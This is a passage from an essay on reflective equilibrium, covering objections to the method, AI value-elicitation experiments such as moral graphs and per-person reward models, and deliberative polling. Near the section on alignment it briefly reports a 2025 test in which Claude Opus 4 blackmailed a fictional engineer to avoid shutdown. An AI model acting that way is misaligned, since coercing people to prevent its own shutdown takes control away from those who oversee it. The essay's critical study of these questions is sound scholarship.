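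Knight reports a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which order and framing affected the judgments of professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that a person who knows about order effects can allow for them. She could simply go through the cases again in a different order and trust only the judgments that stay the same. The man's verdicts on the doctor and the staff would pass this test, but his verdict on his family would not.

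Rawls accepted that one person might have several equilibria and that the course of her reflection might determine which one she reaches. Scanlon advises two people who reach different equilibria to retrace their reasoning, find where they diverged, and ask who made the better decision at each point. If neither can fault the other, both views may be equally justified. This is a reasonable way to live with disagreement, but it means two people can pass the test with opposite answers, so passing can't show which of them is right.

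### Prejudice that holds together

Richard Brandt made the more basic objection in 1979 that a person's confidence in a moral judgment is no reason to think it credible, and that fitting doubtful judgments together does not make them less doubtful. For example, a prejudiced person may make his judgments consistent and still be prejudiced.

How serious this problem is depends on what the prejudice rests on. Suppose a landlord refuses tenants from some ethnic group because he believes that they don't pay their rent. The belief is false, and a careful search for wide reflective equilibrium should expose it, because wide reflective equilibrium includes facts about the world. A second landlord thinks that people from this group matter less than others. He has made no factual mistake, and his principles may fit his judgments perfectly, so the procedure is less likely to remove his endorsement than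 the first landlord's.

*Probabilifying reflective equilibrium* (2024) proposes a different formal account, in which a person in equilibrium accepts exactly what follows from the comprehensive theory she finds most probable. Her views must therefore be consistent and include everything they imply. But the second landlord could also meet this standard, because it uses his own probabilities.

Kelly and McGrath's believer in occasional random killing is an extreme version of the second landlord. One reply is that the process itself justifies a view, and that someone who has faced every relevant argument has a better justified view than someone who has faced none. The comparison is true, but it doesn't make either view acceptable. Knight compares the believer in random killing to a scientist with an unshakable commitment to creationism, whose conclusions are unreasonable even though he seems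 to follow scientific procedure. On this view, bad results from bad starting points are not a fault peculiar to reflective equilibrium.

Removing the bad starting points first would require a moral standard for identifying them, and the procedure is supposed to work out what that standard should be. Scanlon instead says that one can grant that a person has searched conscientiously for equilibrium without granting that she is justified in accepting the result. This protects the method from the counterexamples, but it makes reaching equilibrium at most evidence for a view, and the strength of that evidence depends on where the person started.

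### People who are content with a fallacy

The examples in Stich and Nisbett are useful because they concern reasoning about chance, where, unlike in ethics, someone can check the final answer. A gambler who has lost all evening on one number may think that it is now more likely to come up. Many people reason this way, and Stich and Nisbett see no sign that they would reject the rule if someone spelled it out for them. Henry Coppée, a professor of philosophy, endorsed it in a logic textbook in the 1870s. His rule and his inferences fitted together, so both were justified by Goodman's standard, even though both were wrong.

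Their other examples include a table of medical results. Of the treated patients, 581 recovered and 83 did not. Of the untreated patients, 287 recovered and 41 did not. The recovery rate is 87.5% in both groups, so the treatment appears to do nothing. Many people still concluded that it worked, explaining that most of the treated patients got better. Stich and Nisbett admit that they have more evidence that people use such rules than that people would keep them on reflection.

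A follower of Goodman can answer that these people have not finished the procedure. Someone who believes that spins of a roulette wheel are independent already holds a belief that conflicts with the gambler's rule, and a teacher could show her the conflict. This seems right for the gambler, and it is a good argument for wide reflective equilibrium over narrow. But the teacher knows from probability theory which rule is correct. A teacher who lacked that knowledge and believed the fallacy could use the same method to train people out of the correct rule.

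People may also rarely finish the procedure. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left many conflicts between the rule and their choices unresolved even when they saw the two side by side, so people who work alone probably finish even less often.

Stich later argued in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity* that the method fails at the larger task of choosing between different ways of thinking. If groups of people reason differently and each group's rules fit its own practice, that fit does not show which group reasons better.

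### Brandt's test of desires

Brandt distrusted moral judgments as a starting point, so he proposed to begin with desires. In a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly brings to mind all the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and without errors of logic. Her desires are rational if they would survive this process and irrational if they would fade. For example, a man who has feared dogs since one bit him as a child might lose the fear after dwelling on how rarely dogs bite, and by Brandt's test the fear would be irrational.

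This test is attractive because it depends on no moral opinion, so the man's neighbours could agree on the result whatever they thought about ethics. But the process is imaginary, since nobody can call up all the relevant facts. A cruel desire might also survive if the person knows exactly what his victims feel and enjoys it.

The philosopher David Velleman criticised the assumption that there is one ideally vivid way to present a fact. People can take in the same fact as a number, a story or a film, and each may affect their desires differently. A smoker's wish to keep smoking might survive the statistics on lung cancer, disappear after a film from a cancer ward, and return after an equally truthful film about old friends smoking together on a porch. Facts and logic do not determine which film to show, so someone has to choose. The Hong Kong chatbot had the same power when it picked which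 fair considerations to raise.

### One person's equilibrium and a public's

In the procedure described so far, one person supplies the judgments and principles and adjusts them. Baderin (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?*, asks whose judgments and principles should go into the process and who should adjust them. Philosophers have given at least four answers.

| Account | Source of the principles | Source of the judgments | Who adjusts them |
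|---|---|---|---|
| Daniels and most others | Philosopher | Philosopher | Philosopher |
| Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit | Philosopher and public | Philosopher and public | Philosopher, perhaps with the public |
| David Miller | Public | Philosopher | Philosopher |
| The early Rawls | Philosopher | Public | Philosopher |

Wolff and de-Shalit interviewed people in depth while working out a theory of disadvantage, and revised the theory as they went. Baderin thinks their method expects too much of the public, who may not have general principles to offer. She prefers to have the public judge particular cases and the philosopher supply the principles. A philosopher who has defended a principle for years may judge every case by it, which is the worry behind the seventh of Rawls's 1951 conditions. Members of the public are less likely to have a theory to protect.

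In reply to the objection that philosophers have more practice at making considered judgments, Baderin argues that the case for their greater reliability is too weak to justify leaving everyone else out. The findings on order and framing effects among professional philosophers support her.

Daniels had a different reason for keeping the process individual. A philosopher who admits only widely shared judgments may discard an unpopular one that would have led to a better principle. Baderin's proposal doesn't require agreement at the start, but it needs some rule for cases that divide the public.

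A public equilibrium can also serve to make political principles legitimate. Rawls later hoped that citizens with different religions and philosophies would each reach their own equilibrium and converge on the same political principles for different reasons. The principles would then be legitimate even to people who still disagreed about religion and philosophy. Baderin sets this purpose aside and treats the method as a way of finding out what is right. She doubts that the method would work well for politics, because examining people's deeper commitments may uncover disagreements that they could have left alone in reaching a practical agreement.

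Other researchers have used surveys instead of interviews, which lets them include far more people. In surveys, and in Baderin's own version, the two sides no longer adjust to each other as Goodman described. The philosopher can overrule a public judgment that doesn't fit her principle, but the people who made it don't hear her reasons and have no chance to change their minds. Unless someone asks them again, their side of the equilibrium consists of first reactions.

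## Reflective procedures in experiments on norms for AI

Some researchers who collect judgments to write norms for AI systems have tried to include reflection in the process, so that they get more than first reactions. In moral graph elicitation, Klingefjord and colleagues had a chatbot interview people about their values, then asked them to judge other people's changes of value. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, had a language model question people about their verdicts on an AI agent's behaviour. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, leave most of the reconsidering to experts, who compare the public's judgments with moral theories.

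| | Moral graph elicitation | Reflective reward design | Collective reflective equilibrium in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | A chat about how an AI should answer a difficult question | Verdicts on an agent's behaviour, with reasons | Data on public attitudes, moral theories and guidelines |
| What participants reconsider | How to put their own value, then whether a fictional person's change of value was a gain | Which features of the behaviour matter to them | Usually nothing, because policymakers do the reconsidering |
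| What comes out | A map of values, linked by majority votes | A model that predicts one person's verdicts | A policy recommendation |
| Asked again after a delay? | No, though a follow-up asked whether the result was fair | No | Not in the published case |
| Shown the opposing case? | No | Only as other features to consider | Not in the published case |

### From an interview to a values card

In moral graph elicitation, participants first chose one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT: a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion, a parent's about how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or a question about what weapons the January 6th rioters used. A GPT-4 chatbot then asked each participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

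Klingefjord and colleagues set out to collect values rather than rules or slogans. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define a value as a criterion that people use in choosing and that matters to them for its own sake. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend checks that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a real conversation, but only the second criterion reflects something she cherishes. If a participant offered a slogan, the chatbot asked what good thing the slogan protects, when she had lived by it, or whom she admires for it. It then wrote a card, which she could edit, with a title and a short list of things to pay attention to. Almost all participants (97%) got as far as a card.

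One participant began by writing that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that abortion is murder. When the chatbot asked about her own life, she said she had once thought she was pregnant at college and would have had an abortion, but had changed her mind as her faith matured. The chatbot wrote her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT would help users keep to their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage Muslims or Buddhists to keep to theirs. The chatbot replied that her card would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with everyone, and she accepted it for fellow Christians only.

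That assurance is hard to reconcile with the project, which puts all the cards into one shared map. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the same trial, describes the goal as one model that people all around the world can consider wise.

She did reflect during the interview, since she moved from a slogan to an experience that had shaped her view. Her approval of the card is weaker evidence that it expresses her own view, because the chatbot chose the questions and wrote the card, and she approved it within minutes. People in the choice-blindness experiments accepted and even defended answers they had never given. It is therefore only mildly reassuring that 89% of participants in the chatbot interviews felt well represented, or that 95% were still satisfied after software had merged cards with the same content.

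### Three stories and a vote

The merging left 85 values, and participants then judged how these values relate to one another. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second.

They give the example of a parent who wants to instil discipline and later wants to spark the child's curiosity instead. If the parent wanted discipline because it gives a child a sense of achievement, and curiosity does this better, the move is a gain in wisdom. A move from curiosity to a healthy family life is only a shift in focus, because the parent has decided that something different matters. The map should not link these two values.

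The definition has a weakness that the example doesn't show. A man who joins a fanatical party may find that loyalty to it covers everything he used to want from honesty and kindness, and say that it clarified what he had been looking for. By the definition, he considers loyalty wiser than honesty and kindness. Klingefjord and colleagues rely on other people's votes to catch such cases, but they admit that voters may not use "wiser" in the sense they defined.

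GPT-4 wrote the stories that people voted on. One prompt had it group values that might be better and worse versions of each other. For each pair, it described what both values were really about, what the second clarified about the first, and how each item on the first value's card would change. Each participant voted on three stories close to her own concerns.

A link entered the map if a majority said yes. The earlier report describes two further filters that removed a link if a substantial minority thought the change went the wrong way, or if the answers were scattered. The final map had 100 links. Five hundred people read three stories each, so they cast at most 1,500 votes, or about 15 per link on average, and fewer if some votes went to links that failed. With 15 voters, a change that only 45% of the population would call a gain would get a majority about a third of the time.

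Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, to find the winning values. A value ranks high if other values lead to it, and higher still if those values also rank high. They checked this on "Informed Autonomy", the value that came up most often in 60 conversations with people who had had an abortion or considered one. It rose to the top as more votes came in, while it slipped slightly in a plain vote count.

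If this happened generally, the map would identify the people who know most about a question without anyone having to name them in advance. So far it has happened for one value in one scenario. PageRank also passes on mistakes in the same way, because a link that points in the wrong direction raises the score of every value further up the chain.

### Agreement with a one-sided story

Participants who read about the parent who discovered curiosity do not read about a parent who let his son follow his interests for years, found that the boy never finished anything, and decided that curiosity had needed discipline all along. GPT-4 could presumably write this second story as smoothly as the first.

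The Meaning Alignment Institute was encouraged by how rarely people disagreed. Of 71 possible links with enough votes to consider, only two fell out because voters disagreed about which value was wiser. But a vote that nearly every candidate passes can't do much to separate good candidates from bad ones. By Bayes' rule, passing can multiply the probability that a link is right by at most 1 divided by the share of candidates that pass. If 69 of 71 passed, that is a factor of 1.03. A link with a 50% chance of being a real gain in wisdom would rise to 51% at most, and one with a 90% chance to 93%. (The vote did somewhat more sorting if other links failed because the answers were scattered, which the institute does not count.)

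So if most of the links are right, it is mainly because GPT-4 proposed good ones. It may well have done so, since its instructions were to pair only values that could plausibly be better and worse versions of each other. But the map would then record a language model's output about which values are wiser, to which 500 Americans did not object.

Researchers could test whether the votes depend on the values or on the storytelling by reversing the stories, much as Costello and colleagues reversed the chatbot's side on conspiracy theories. Half of the participants would read about a parent who moves from discipline to curiosity, and the other half about one who moves from curiosity to discipline. If 75% called the first change a gain and 20% called the second one a gain, the votes would depend on the values. Figures of 75% and 70% would mean that the storytelling determines the votes, so the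 direction of the link depends on which story GPT-4 happened to write.

Klingefjord and colleagues concede part of this, saying that their process is open to bias from the model and that more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people. The institute, writing about future AI systems that might extend the map, goes further and requires that the reasoning be hard to counterfeit, meaning that an AI could not make arbitrary changes of value sound good. Nobody has yet shown that GPT-4's stories meet this condition.

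Klingefjord and colleagues suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from the interviews. The woman who changed her mind about abortion after college has such a story, but other women have moved in the opposite direction, and some of them would also say they grew wiser. Real stories would help only if participants read about changes in both directions.

The nearest thing to a second question came after the vote, when Klingefjord and colleagues showed people their own value beside its neighbours in the map and asked them about the result. The paper describes this question in two ways. According to the main text, 89% agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position. According to an appendix, 89% of those whose value had lost endorsed the winning value over their own. The appendix's result would be much more impressive, since a person can accept that her value lost fairly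 and still think it was the right one. In neither version did people vote again on the same story after a delay.

Participants saw a mixture of cards from interviews about their own question and about the other two, and picked those that would be wise to apply. They picked 38.2% of the cards from their own question and 38.3% of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values on the cards carry over to new situations. It is also possible that the cards are agreeable enough to suit almost any question, as Sidgwick found with the maxims of ordinary morality.

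At the time of the 2024 paper, the team was already fine-tuning a model on a new, larger map and planned to test whether users prefer that model. Their preference would be useful to a developer, but it is another endorsement, so it would not settle whether the links point the right way.

### Policymakers who reconsider for the public

Savulescu and colleagues designed their procedure for policy on new technologies and apply it to driverless cars. Their data come from the Moral Machine, an online survey in which people around the world chose whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The survey collected 40 million data points, which showed nine widespread preferences, including sparing more lives rather than fewer, the young rather than the old, and women rather than men.

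Policymakers should first screen these preferences by discarding answers that depend on wording or a passing mood, and by checking that people understood the question, had time to think, and represent the population. They should also compare what people say with what people do. In surveys, fewer than 45% of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of those who receive the diagnosis do.

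The second step is to compare the remaining preferences with moral theories, principles and professional guidelines. The more of these a preference fits, the stronger the case for letting it shape policy. Someone seeking reflective equilibrium would also revise the theories to fit the preferences, but policymakers don't, because they need a defensible policy and not a settled moral philosophy.

| Preference | Kantian view (as in a German government report) | Utilitarian view | Contractualist view | Outcome |
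|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare more people | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Spare the young | Rejects | Accepts | Plausibly accepts, at least for large differences in age | More deliberation, perhaps counting only large differences |
| Spare people without disabilities | Rejects | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Plausibly accepts for very severe disability only | Needs better evidence |
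| Spare women | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Ignore, however popular |

The Kantian view treats all people as equal and forbids trading some off against others. Contractualists ask what people would choose if they did not know whether they would be the passenger or the pedestrian.

This seems a sensible way to make policy, and it gives reasons for ignoring some popular preferences that a simple vote would adopt. But it has several weaknesses as a test of endorsements. As in Baderin's proposal, the people whose preference is overruled, such as those who would spare women, never hear why. Savulescu and colleagues would like citizens' juries to deliberate before the policymakers do, where feasible, but the driverless-car case includes no jury.

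The outcome also depends on which theories go on the list. Savulescu and colleagues admit that many, perhaps all, moral theories rest partly on the intuitions of a handful of philosophers. If philosophers rejected some theory because it would let five people die to give one an equal chance, then the agreement between the public and the remaining theories counts that intuition twice. Daniels required independent support for background theories to prevent this. It may not matter on this point because the public is so united. In another study that Savulescu and colleagues cite, 107 of 109 people would save five lives rather than one, and two would toss a coin.

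Savulescu and colleagues expect the screening to remove preferences that obviously fail the comparison with theory, which might include a preference for one's own ethnic group. No government should act on that preference, but a screen that removes judgments because of what they recommend cannot also provide evidence that the remaining ones are sound. Rawls's definition of a competent judge avoids this circularity.

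Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu (2026), in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, compare the procedure with referendums on whether health services with limited resources should take account of patients' responsibility for their own health. They argue that a referendum gives a coarse answer and risks a tyranny of the majority, while the procedure can show under what conditions people hold a view and why, and can screen for prejudice. Their standard is political legitimacy, which a policy can have without being wise. One advantage of a referendum as a test is that the campaign usually presents voters with both sides.

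### Explaining a verdict to a language model

Blair and colleagues' work is closer to an experiment on individual reflection. Reward models are programs that score an AI agent's behaviour during training in place of a human judge. Developers usually train one on many people's judgments, which can hide minority views, so Blair and colleagues built a separate one for each person.

In their first study, 21 people from the University of Waterloo watched short clips of a simulated farm. Four agents each own an orchard on a six-by-six grid, and one of them picks apples while the participant judges whether it is being respectful. The procedure went as follows:

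1. The system sorted a large pool of clips into groups by similarity and chose a typical clip from each, so that the participant saw varied behaviour. She explained in one to three sentences whether each was respectful.
2. A language model guessed which features her verdicts depended on, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard. It also suggested others, such as whether it steals apples or picks up garbage. She said whether the guess was right and whether the other features mattered.
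3. If this changed her mind, she could go back and explain the first clips again.
4. The system then looked for clips on which its prediction of her verdict was least certain and asked her about those. It measured uncertainty as

$$U = 1 - |p_1 - p_0|$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the probabilities it gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful". *U* is 1 when the two are equally likely and 0 when the model has no doubt.

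Each participant then labelled 50 further scenarios. Blair and colleagues tested each person's model on 20 of these labels and used the other 30 to train small neural networks for comparison. A second study with nine people used crash dilemmas from the Moral Machine.

| How often the model matched the person | Respect on the farm | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
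| Language model without it | 59% | 53% |
| Small network trained on 30 of her own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Small network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The farm figures are balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on "respectful" clips and on "disrespectful" ones, so guessing scores 50%. The dialogue seems to have helped in both studies, although the estimated 12-point gain for the cars is uncertain, with a range from 4 to 27. On the cars, an ordinary network with 30 labels did better than the dialogue, which needed only six examples.

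It is less clear that reflection produced the gain. According to the 2024 paper, the comparison model received only what participants had said before the reflective step. If so, it also lacked the explanations of the uncertain clips, which are useful even without reflection. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, report the same studies and figures, but there the comparison model does use clips chosen for uncertainty. If that description is correct, more of the gain can be attributed to the dialogue.

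The dialogue may have helped people describe their views without changing them. Only seven of the 21 participants in the first study, and one of the nine in the second, revised their first explanations. Blair and colleagues suggest that structured reflection improves communication even when a person's opinion stays the same.

In interviews, some participants said that their idea of respect had changed. Several attributed this to features the language model had suggested, which makes the accuracy figures hard to interpret. If the model suggests that picking up garbage is respectful, and the woman then labels clips accordingly, its predictions improve because she has moved toward its view. She gave her labels directly after the conversation, when a temporary shift like the one Rahman and colleagues found would still have affected them. Labels collected before the dialogue would help show whether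 the model had described her existing view better or changed it, and labels collected again two weeks later would show whether any change lasted.

The first study also bears on moral graphs, because its participants still disagreed about what respect is after all this reflection. They used 12 different features, and only one pair relied on the same set. Agreement on the labels was 0.34 (0.46 for the cars), where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The network trained on everybody's labels did no better than guessing, although it had 630 of them. Voters on the moral graph agreed much more, but they were judging whether a character in a story had grown. People may agree that respect is wiser than rudeness and still disagree about whether it is respectful to enter a neighbour's orchard to clear his garbage.

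### Alignment methods as wide reflective equilibrium

In these experiments, people reflect and a model learns the result. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) argues that the training of language models itself resembles reflective equilibrium. Developers start from many contradictory human judgments in the training data, filter them, propose principles, test the model's behaviour against the principles, and repeat. The paper's main example is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticise and revise its own answers using a written list of principles.

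From this comparison, Brophy argues that if careful filtering and a willingness to revise can justify a person's moral beliefs, they can also lend some justification to a model's training, which developers otherwise judge mainly by its outputs. He finds that Constitutional AI falls short of this standard because its principles are used to correct the model's answers but are never revised in light of them. He recommends letting firm judgments about cases change the constitution, as they would change principles in reflective equilibrium.

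That recommendation is reasonable and follows from the method. The argument from resemblance to justification is weaker, because the objections to reflective equilibrium also apply to it. A developer whose principles and test cases share a blind spot will reach an equilibrium with the same blind spot, like the prejudiced landlord whose principles fit his judgments. Comparing two procedures step by step also can't show that models trained one way behave better than models trained another way. That would take an experiment in which judges compare two versions of a model, one with fixed principles and one whose principles change in response to cases, without knowing which is which.

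Brophy also cites a May 2025 test in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. He takes this as a sign that training for helpful, harmless and honest answers is too shallow. But reflective equilibrium helps to decide which principles to hold, whereas the model failed under pressure to act on a principle that nobody doubts.

A trained model's endorsement of its constitution is very weak evidence that the constitution is sound, because training tends to produce agreement whatever the document contains. Suppose a model would endorse a sound constitution 99% of the time and a flawed one 98% of the time. The likelihood ratio of its endorsement is then 1.01. An objection would be stronger evidence, with a ratio of 2 in favour of a flaw, because the model would object to a flawed constitution 2% of the time and a sound one 1% of the time.

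People also learn values from those who raise them, so the difference between people and models is one of degree. But most people meet others who grew up with different values, while a developer can choose everything a model learns about its constitution. A more useful check would be to train copies of a model on conflicting constitutions, show each copy the case for the other's constitution, and see whether they move toward the same one. If each copy keeps the constitution it was trained on, its endorsement only reflects its training. Even if the copies converge, they may be returning to biases they share from earlier training.

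### When an agent deliberates in the person's place

A reward model already makes judgments on a person's behalf, many of which the person never sees, because training an agent can take millions or billions of steps, as Blair and colleagues point out. They suggest combining many people's models to make decisions for a group. It would be a small further step to let the models argue with each other and revise their positions, so that software agents deliberate without the people they represent taking part.

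The first risk is that the agents misrepresent the people they vote for. Suppose 100 people would vote 60 to 40 for a rule, and each has an agent that matches their vote 65% of the time, as in the driverless-car study. If the agents are equally likely to get yes and no voters wrong, the rule still passes, by 53 to 47. But if they get 45% of the yes voters wrong and only 20% of the no voters, they still match 65% of the votes overall, and the rule loses 41 to 59. A bias like this is plausible if all the agents run on the same language model, and recruiting more people would not remove it.

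Better agents would reduce this risk, but even an agent that matched the woman perfectly on the day of her interview might not change its views as she would. Seven of the 21 participants in the farm study said that examples which challenged their first idea of respect had led them to broaden it. An agent built before she saw those examples has her old idea. If it changes its answer during a debate, that is no reason to think that she would have changed hers, or that her reasons would have been the same. If it keeps its answer, that may be because someone designed it to be firm. So neither result tests whether she would still endorse her view.

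She also misses the benefits she might have gained by reflecting herself. She has not heard the objections, so she can't say why the result is right or defend it to a neighbour who disagrees. If someone asked her how she came to support it, she could only say that her agent did. By the standards philosophers use for autonomy, it would be hard to call the value her own. Even in the short online study, 75% of participants said they had gained respect for the others, which agents could not have done for them.

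Agents could still usefully search for arguments, as long as they bring the results back to the person. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligent AI could one day propose new links for the moral graph and that people could check them, because participants were willing to endorse values that others judged wiser than their own. That check would mean little unless people saw the best case against each new link as well as the story in its favour, and answered again once the story was no longer fresh in their minds.

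## Deliberative polling

The woman in the online study has faced a delay, an objection and a chatbot alone. In a deliberative poll, she would join a few hundred randomly chosen people to study an issue and discuss it in small groups, and everyone would answer the same questions before and after. The Stanford political scientist James Fishkin introduced the method in the 1990s to find out what the public would think if people had a good opportunity to consider an issue.

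*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) counts over 50 in-person events by Fishkin's centre between 1990 and 2017, and more than 30,000 participants since 2018 on the online platform it describes. Organisers present the answers people give after deliberating as better than their initial ones. For example, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In on the Future* contrasts the considered feedback from deliberation with a "knee-jerk reaction".

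### What each part is for

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the design of deliberative polling, each part of which guards against a way the result could mislead.

| Part of the poll | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| A random sample of the public | Hearing only from people who feel strongly enough to volunteer |
| A survey before anyone sees any material | Mistaking views that people already held for views they formed at the event |
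| A briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, which a committee with differing views checks first | Answers that depend on whose arguments people happened to hear |
| Small groups, formed at random, with a neutral moderator | Groups of like-minded people, and a few people doing all the talking |
| Questions from each group to a panel of experts who disagree | Factual mistakes that nobody in the group can correct |
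| The same survey again, in confidence, with no group vote | Pressure to go along with the group |
| A control group that only answers the surveys | Changes caused by the news, or by answering the same questions twice |

Under the guidelines that Gelauff and colleagues summarise, moderators must not express opinions, ask for a show of hands, add outside information or correct false statements. The ban on corrections keeps them neutral, but a false claim then stands unless another participant challenges it or the group takes it to the experts.

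On the online platform, software moderates the discussion. It limits how long anyone can speak, invites quiet people to contribute and suggests arguments from the briefing that the group has neglected. Running discussions without a human moderator made it possible to check whether moderators steer participants' opinions. A trial in Finland randomly assigned participants to meet in person with a human moderator, meet by video with a human moderator, or use the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups, so human moderators probably did not cause the shifts.

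Deliberative polls invite a random sample, but people can decline. Those willing to give up a weekend to discuss politics may be more open to persuasion than others, and a control group that only fills in questionnaires may include many people who would never have come. A 2022 poll in Norway addressed this by having two groups discuss different topics, so that each could serve as the control for the other. Both groups had agreed to take part, so a difference between them on a topic is unlikely to come from who accepted the invitation. But this design doesn't show that people who declined would have changed in the same way.

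### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States gathered in Dallas from Thursday to Sunday for an event called America in One Room. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited them and a control group of 844. All but three participants finished. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, then questioned experts. Before and after the event, they rated 47 proposals from 0 ("strongly oppose") to 10 ("strongly favor").

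Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized, meaning that at least 15% of each party chose the most extreme rating, 0 for one party and 10 for the other, and most members of each party leaned the same way as its extreme members. The table gives average ratings for seven proposals on which opinion moved a lot and one on which the parties ended up slightly further apart.

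| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.9 | 1.8 | 7.5 | 5.7 |
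| Cut the corporate tax rate from 21% to 15% | 2.5 | 1.6 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Give each newborn a government bond to use at 18 | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

Some of these are very large changes for one weekend. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to go home first fell from 79% to 40%, and the share who supported the trade agreement rose from 23% to 62%. Democratic support for the bonds fell from 62% to 21%. The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, and on 20 the change was significant when compared with the control group, whose views hardly moved. (Discussion often pushes people further toward the side they already favour, which the mixed groups and balanced briefing are meant to prevent.)

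These percentages also limit how many participants can have kept their first opinion. If Democratic support for the bonds fell from 62% to 21%, at most about a third of the original supporters still supported them on Sunday. At most half of the Republicans who wanted immigrants to go home first still did. In the weekly retests of moral dilemmas, by contrast, 86% of ratings stayed on the same side.

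Participants raised reasons that a quick answer might miss. Democrats worried about the cost of some proposals, given the national debt, and about setting one minimum wage for places with very different economies. On immigration, many participants talked about their undocumented relatives or acquaintances.

Democrats already opposed sending immigrants home and came to oppose it more, so people were not simply moving to the middle. Across the polarized proposals, participants moved left on four of the five topics and right on the economy, which is some evidence that the event had no overall political slant. It is weak evidence that the briefing was balanced, though, because a booklet could lean left on immigration and right on taxes.

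Participants also came to like the other party more. On a "feeling thermometer", where higher numbers are warmer, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33 and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings changed by less than a point. Participants with the most extreme policy views warmed the most. The ten Republicans who had given extreme answers on at least 16 of the 26 proposals raised their rating of Democrats from 5 to 29. The scale's lower limit explains some of that increase, since a person who starts at 5 has almost no room to go down.

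Demand effects, in which people give the answers they think the researchers want, are a more serious worry. Participants who have spent a weekend as the organisers' guests may sense that the organisers hope for less hostility. Confidential questionnaires protect them from other participants' disapproval but do not remove their wish to please the organisers. That wish could easily account for some of the warmer feelings, because the nicer answer is obvious. It is a less plausible explanation for Democrats turning against the bonds, since nothing about a friendly weekend suggests that answer. If the wish to please fades once people leave, a later survey at home should show less of this effect.

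### What remained a year later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed participants and the control group again in July 2020, ten months after the Dallas weekend, and then shortly before and after the presidential election. They averaged each person's answers on the 26 polarized proposals into a single score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Participants' scores changed considerably over the weekend. By July much of this change had reversed, and the rest disappeared when compared with the control group.

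So the policy attitudes mostly did not last, but the participants' engagement with politics did. Compared with the control group, they were following the campaign more closely and were more likely to think that their political opinions were worth listening to. They were also better at saying which party controlled the House and which the Senate. That gain was absent at the end of the weekend and appeared only in July, so they had apparently picked up the information by themselves. (The 2021 paper separately reports gains in knowledge about the issues under discussion.)

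In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among the participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. This difference is surprising if participants' policy views had returned to where they started. Fishkin and colleagues attribute it to a "civic awakening", in which the weekend made people more engaged, which later affected how they voted.

Their own estimates imply that the shift in policy views over the weekend accounts for only part of the gap, perhaps a sixth. They calculate that the shift raised the chance of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points on average, and by about 6 among people near the middle of the scale. If nearly everyone chose one of the two main candidates, a 24-point difference in the lead means that Biden's share of the vote was about 12 points higher among participants. Greater confidence, greater knowledge and following the campaign had no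 significant effect on intending to vote for Biden, though they did on intending to vote at all.

The two groups might also have differed from the start. To check, Fishkin and colleagues modelled the control group's voting intentions from characteristics measured before the weekend, including opinions of Biden and Trump. The model predicted most participants' choices well. Its errors were mainly among those near the middle, who favoured Biden more than it predicted. This makes it less likely that a pre-existing difference fully explains the result. The evidence on turnout is weaker. Participants near the middle were 6.4 points more likely than similar people in the control group to say they would vote, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

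Greater engagement may make participants' later answers more informative, but its persistence does not show that the views they held on Sunday were right, because engagement is not an endorsement of any policy. Participants' votes matched their policy views more closely than the control group's did, as one would expect if they had thought more about how the two were connected.

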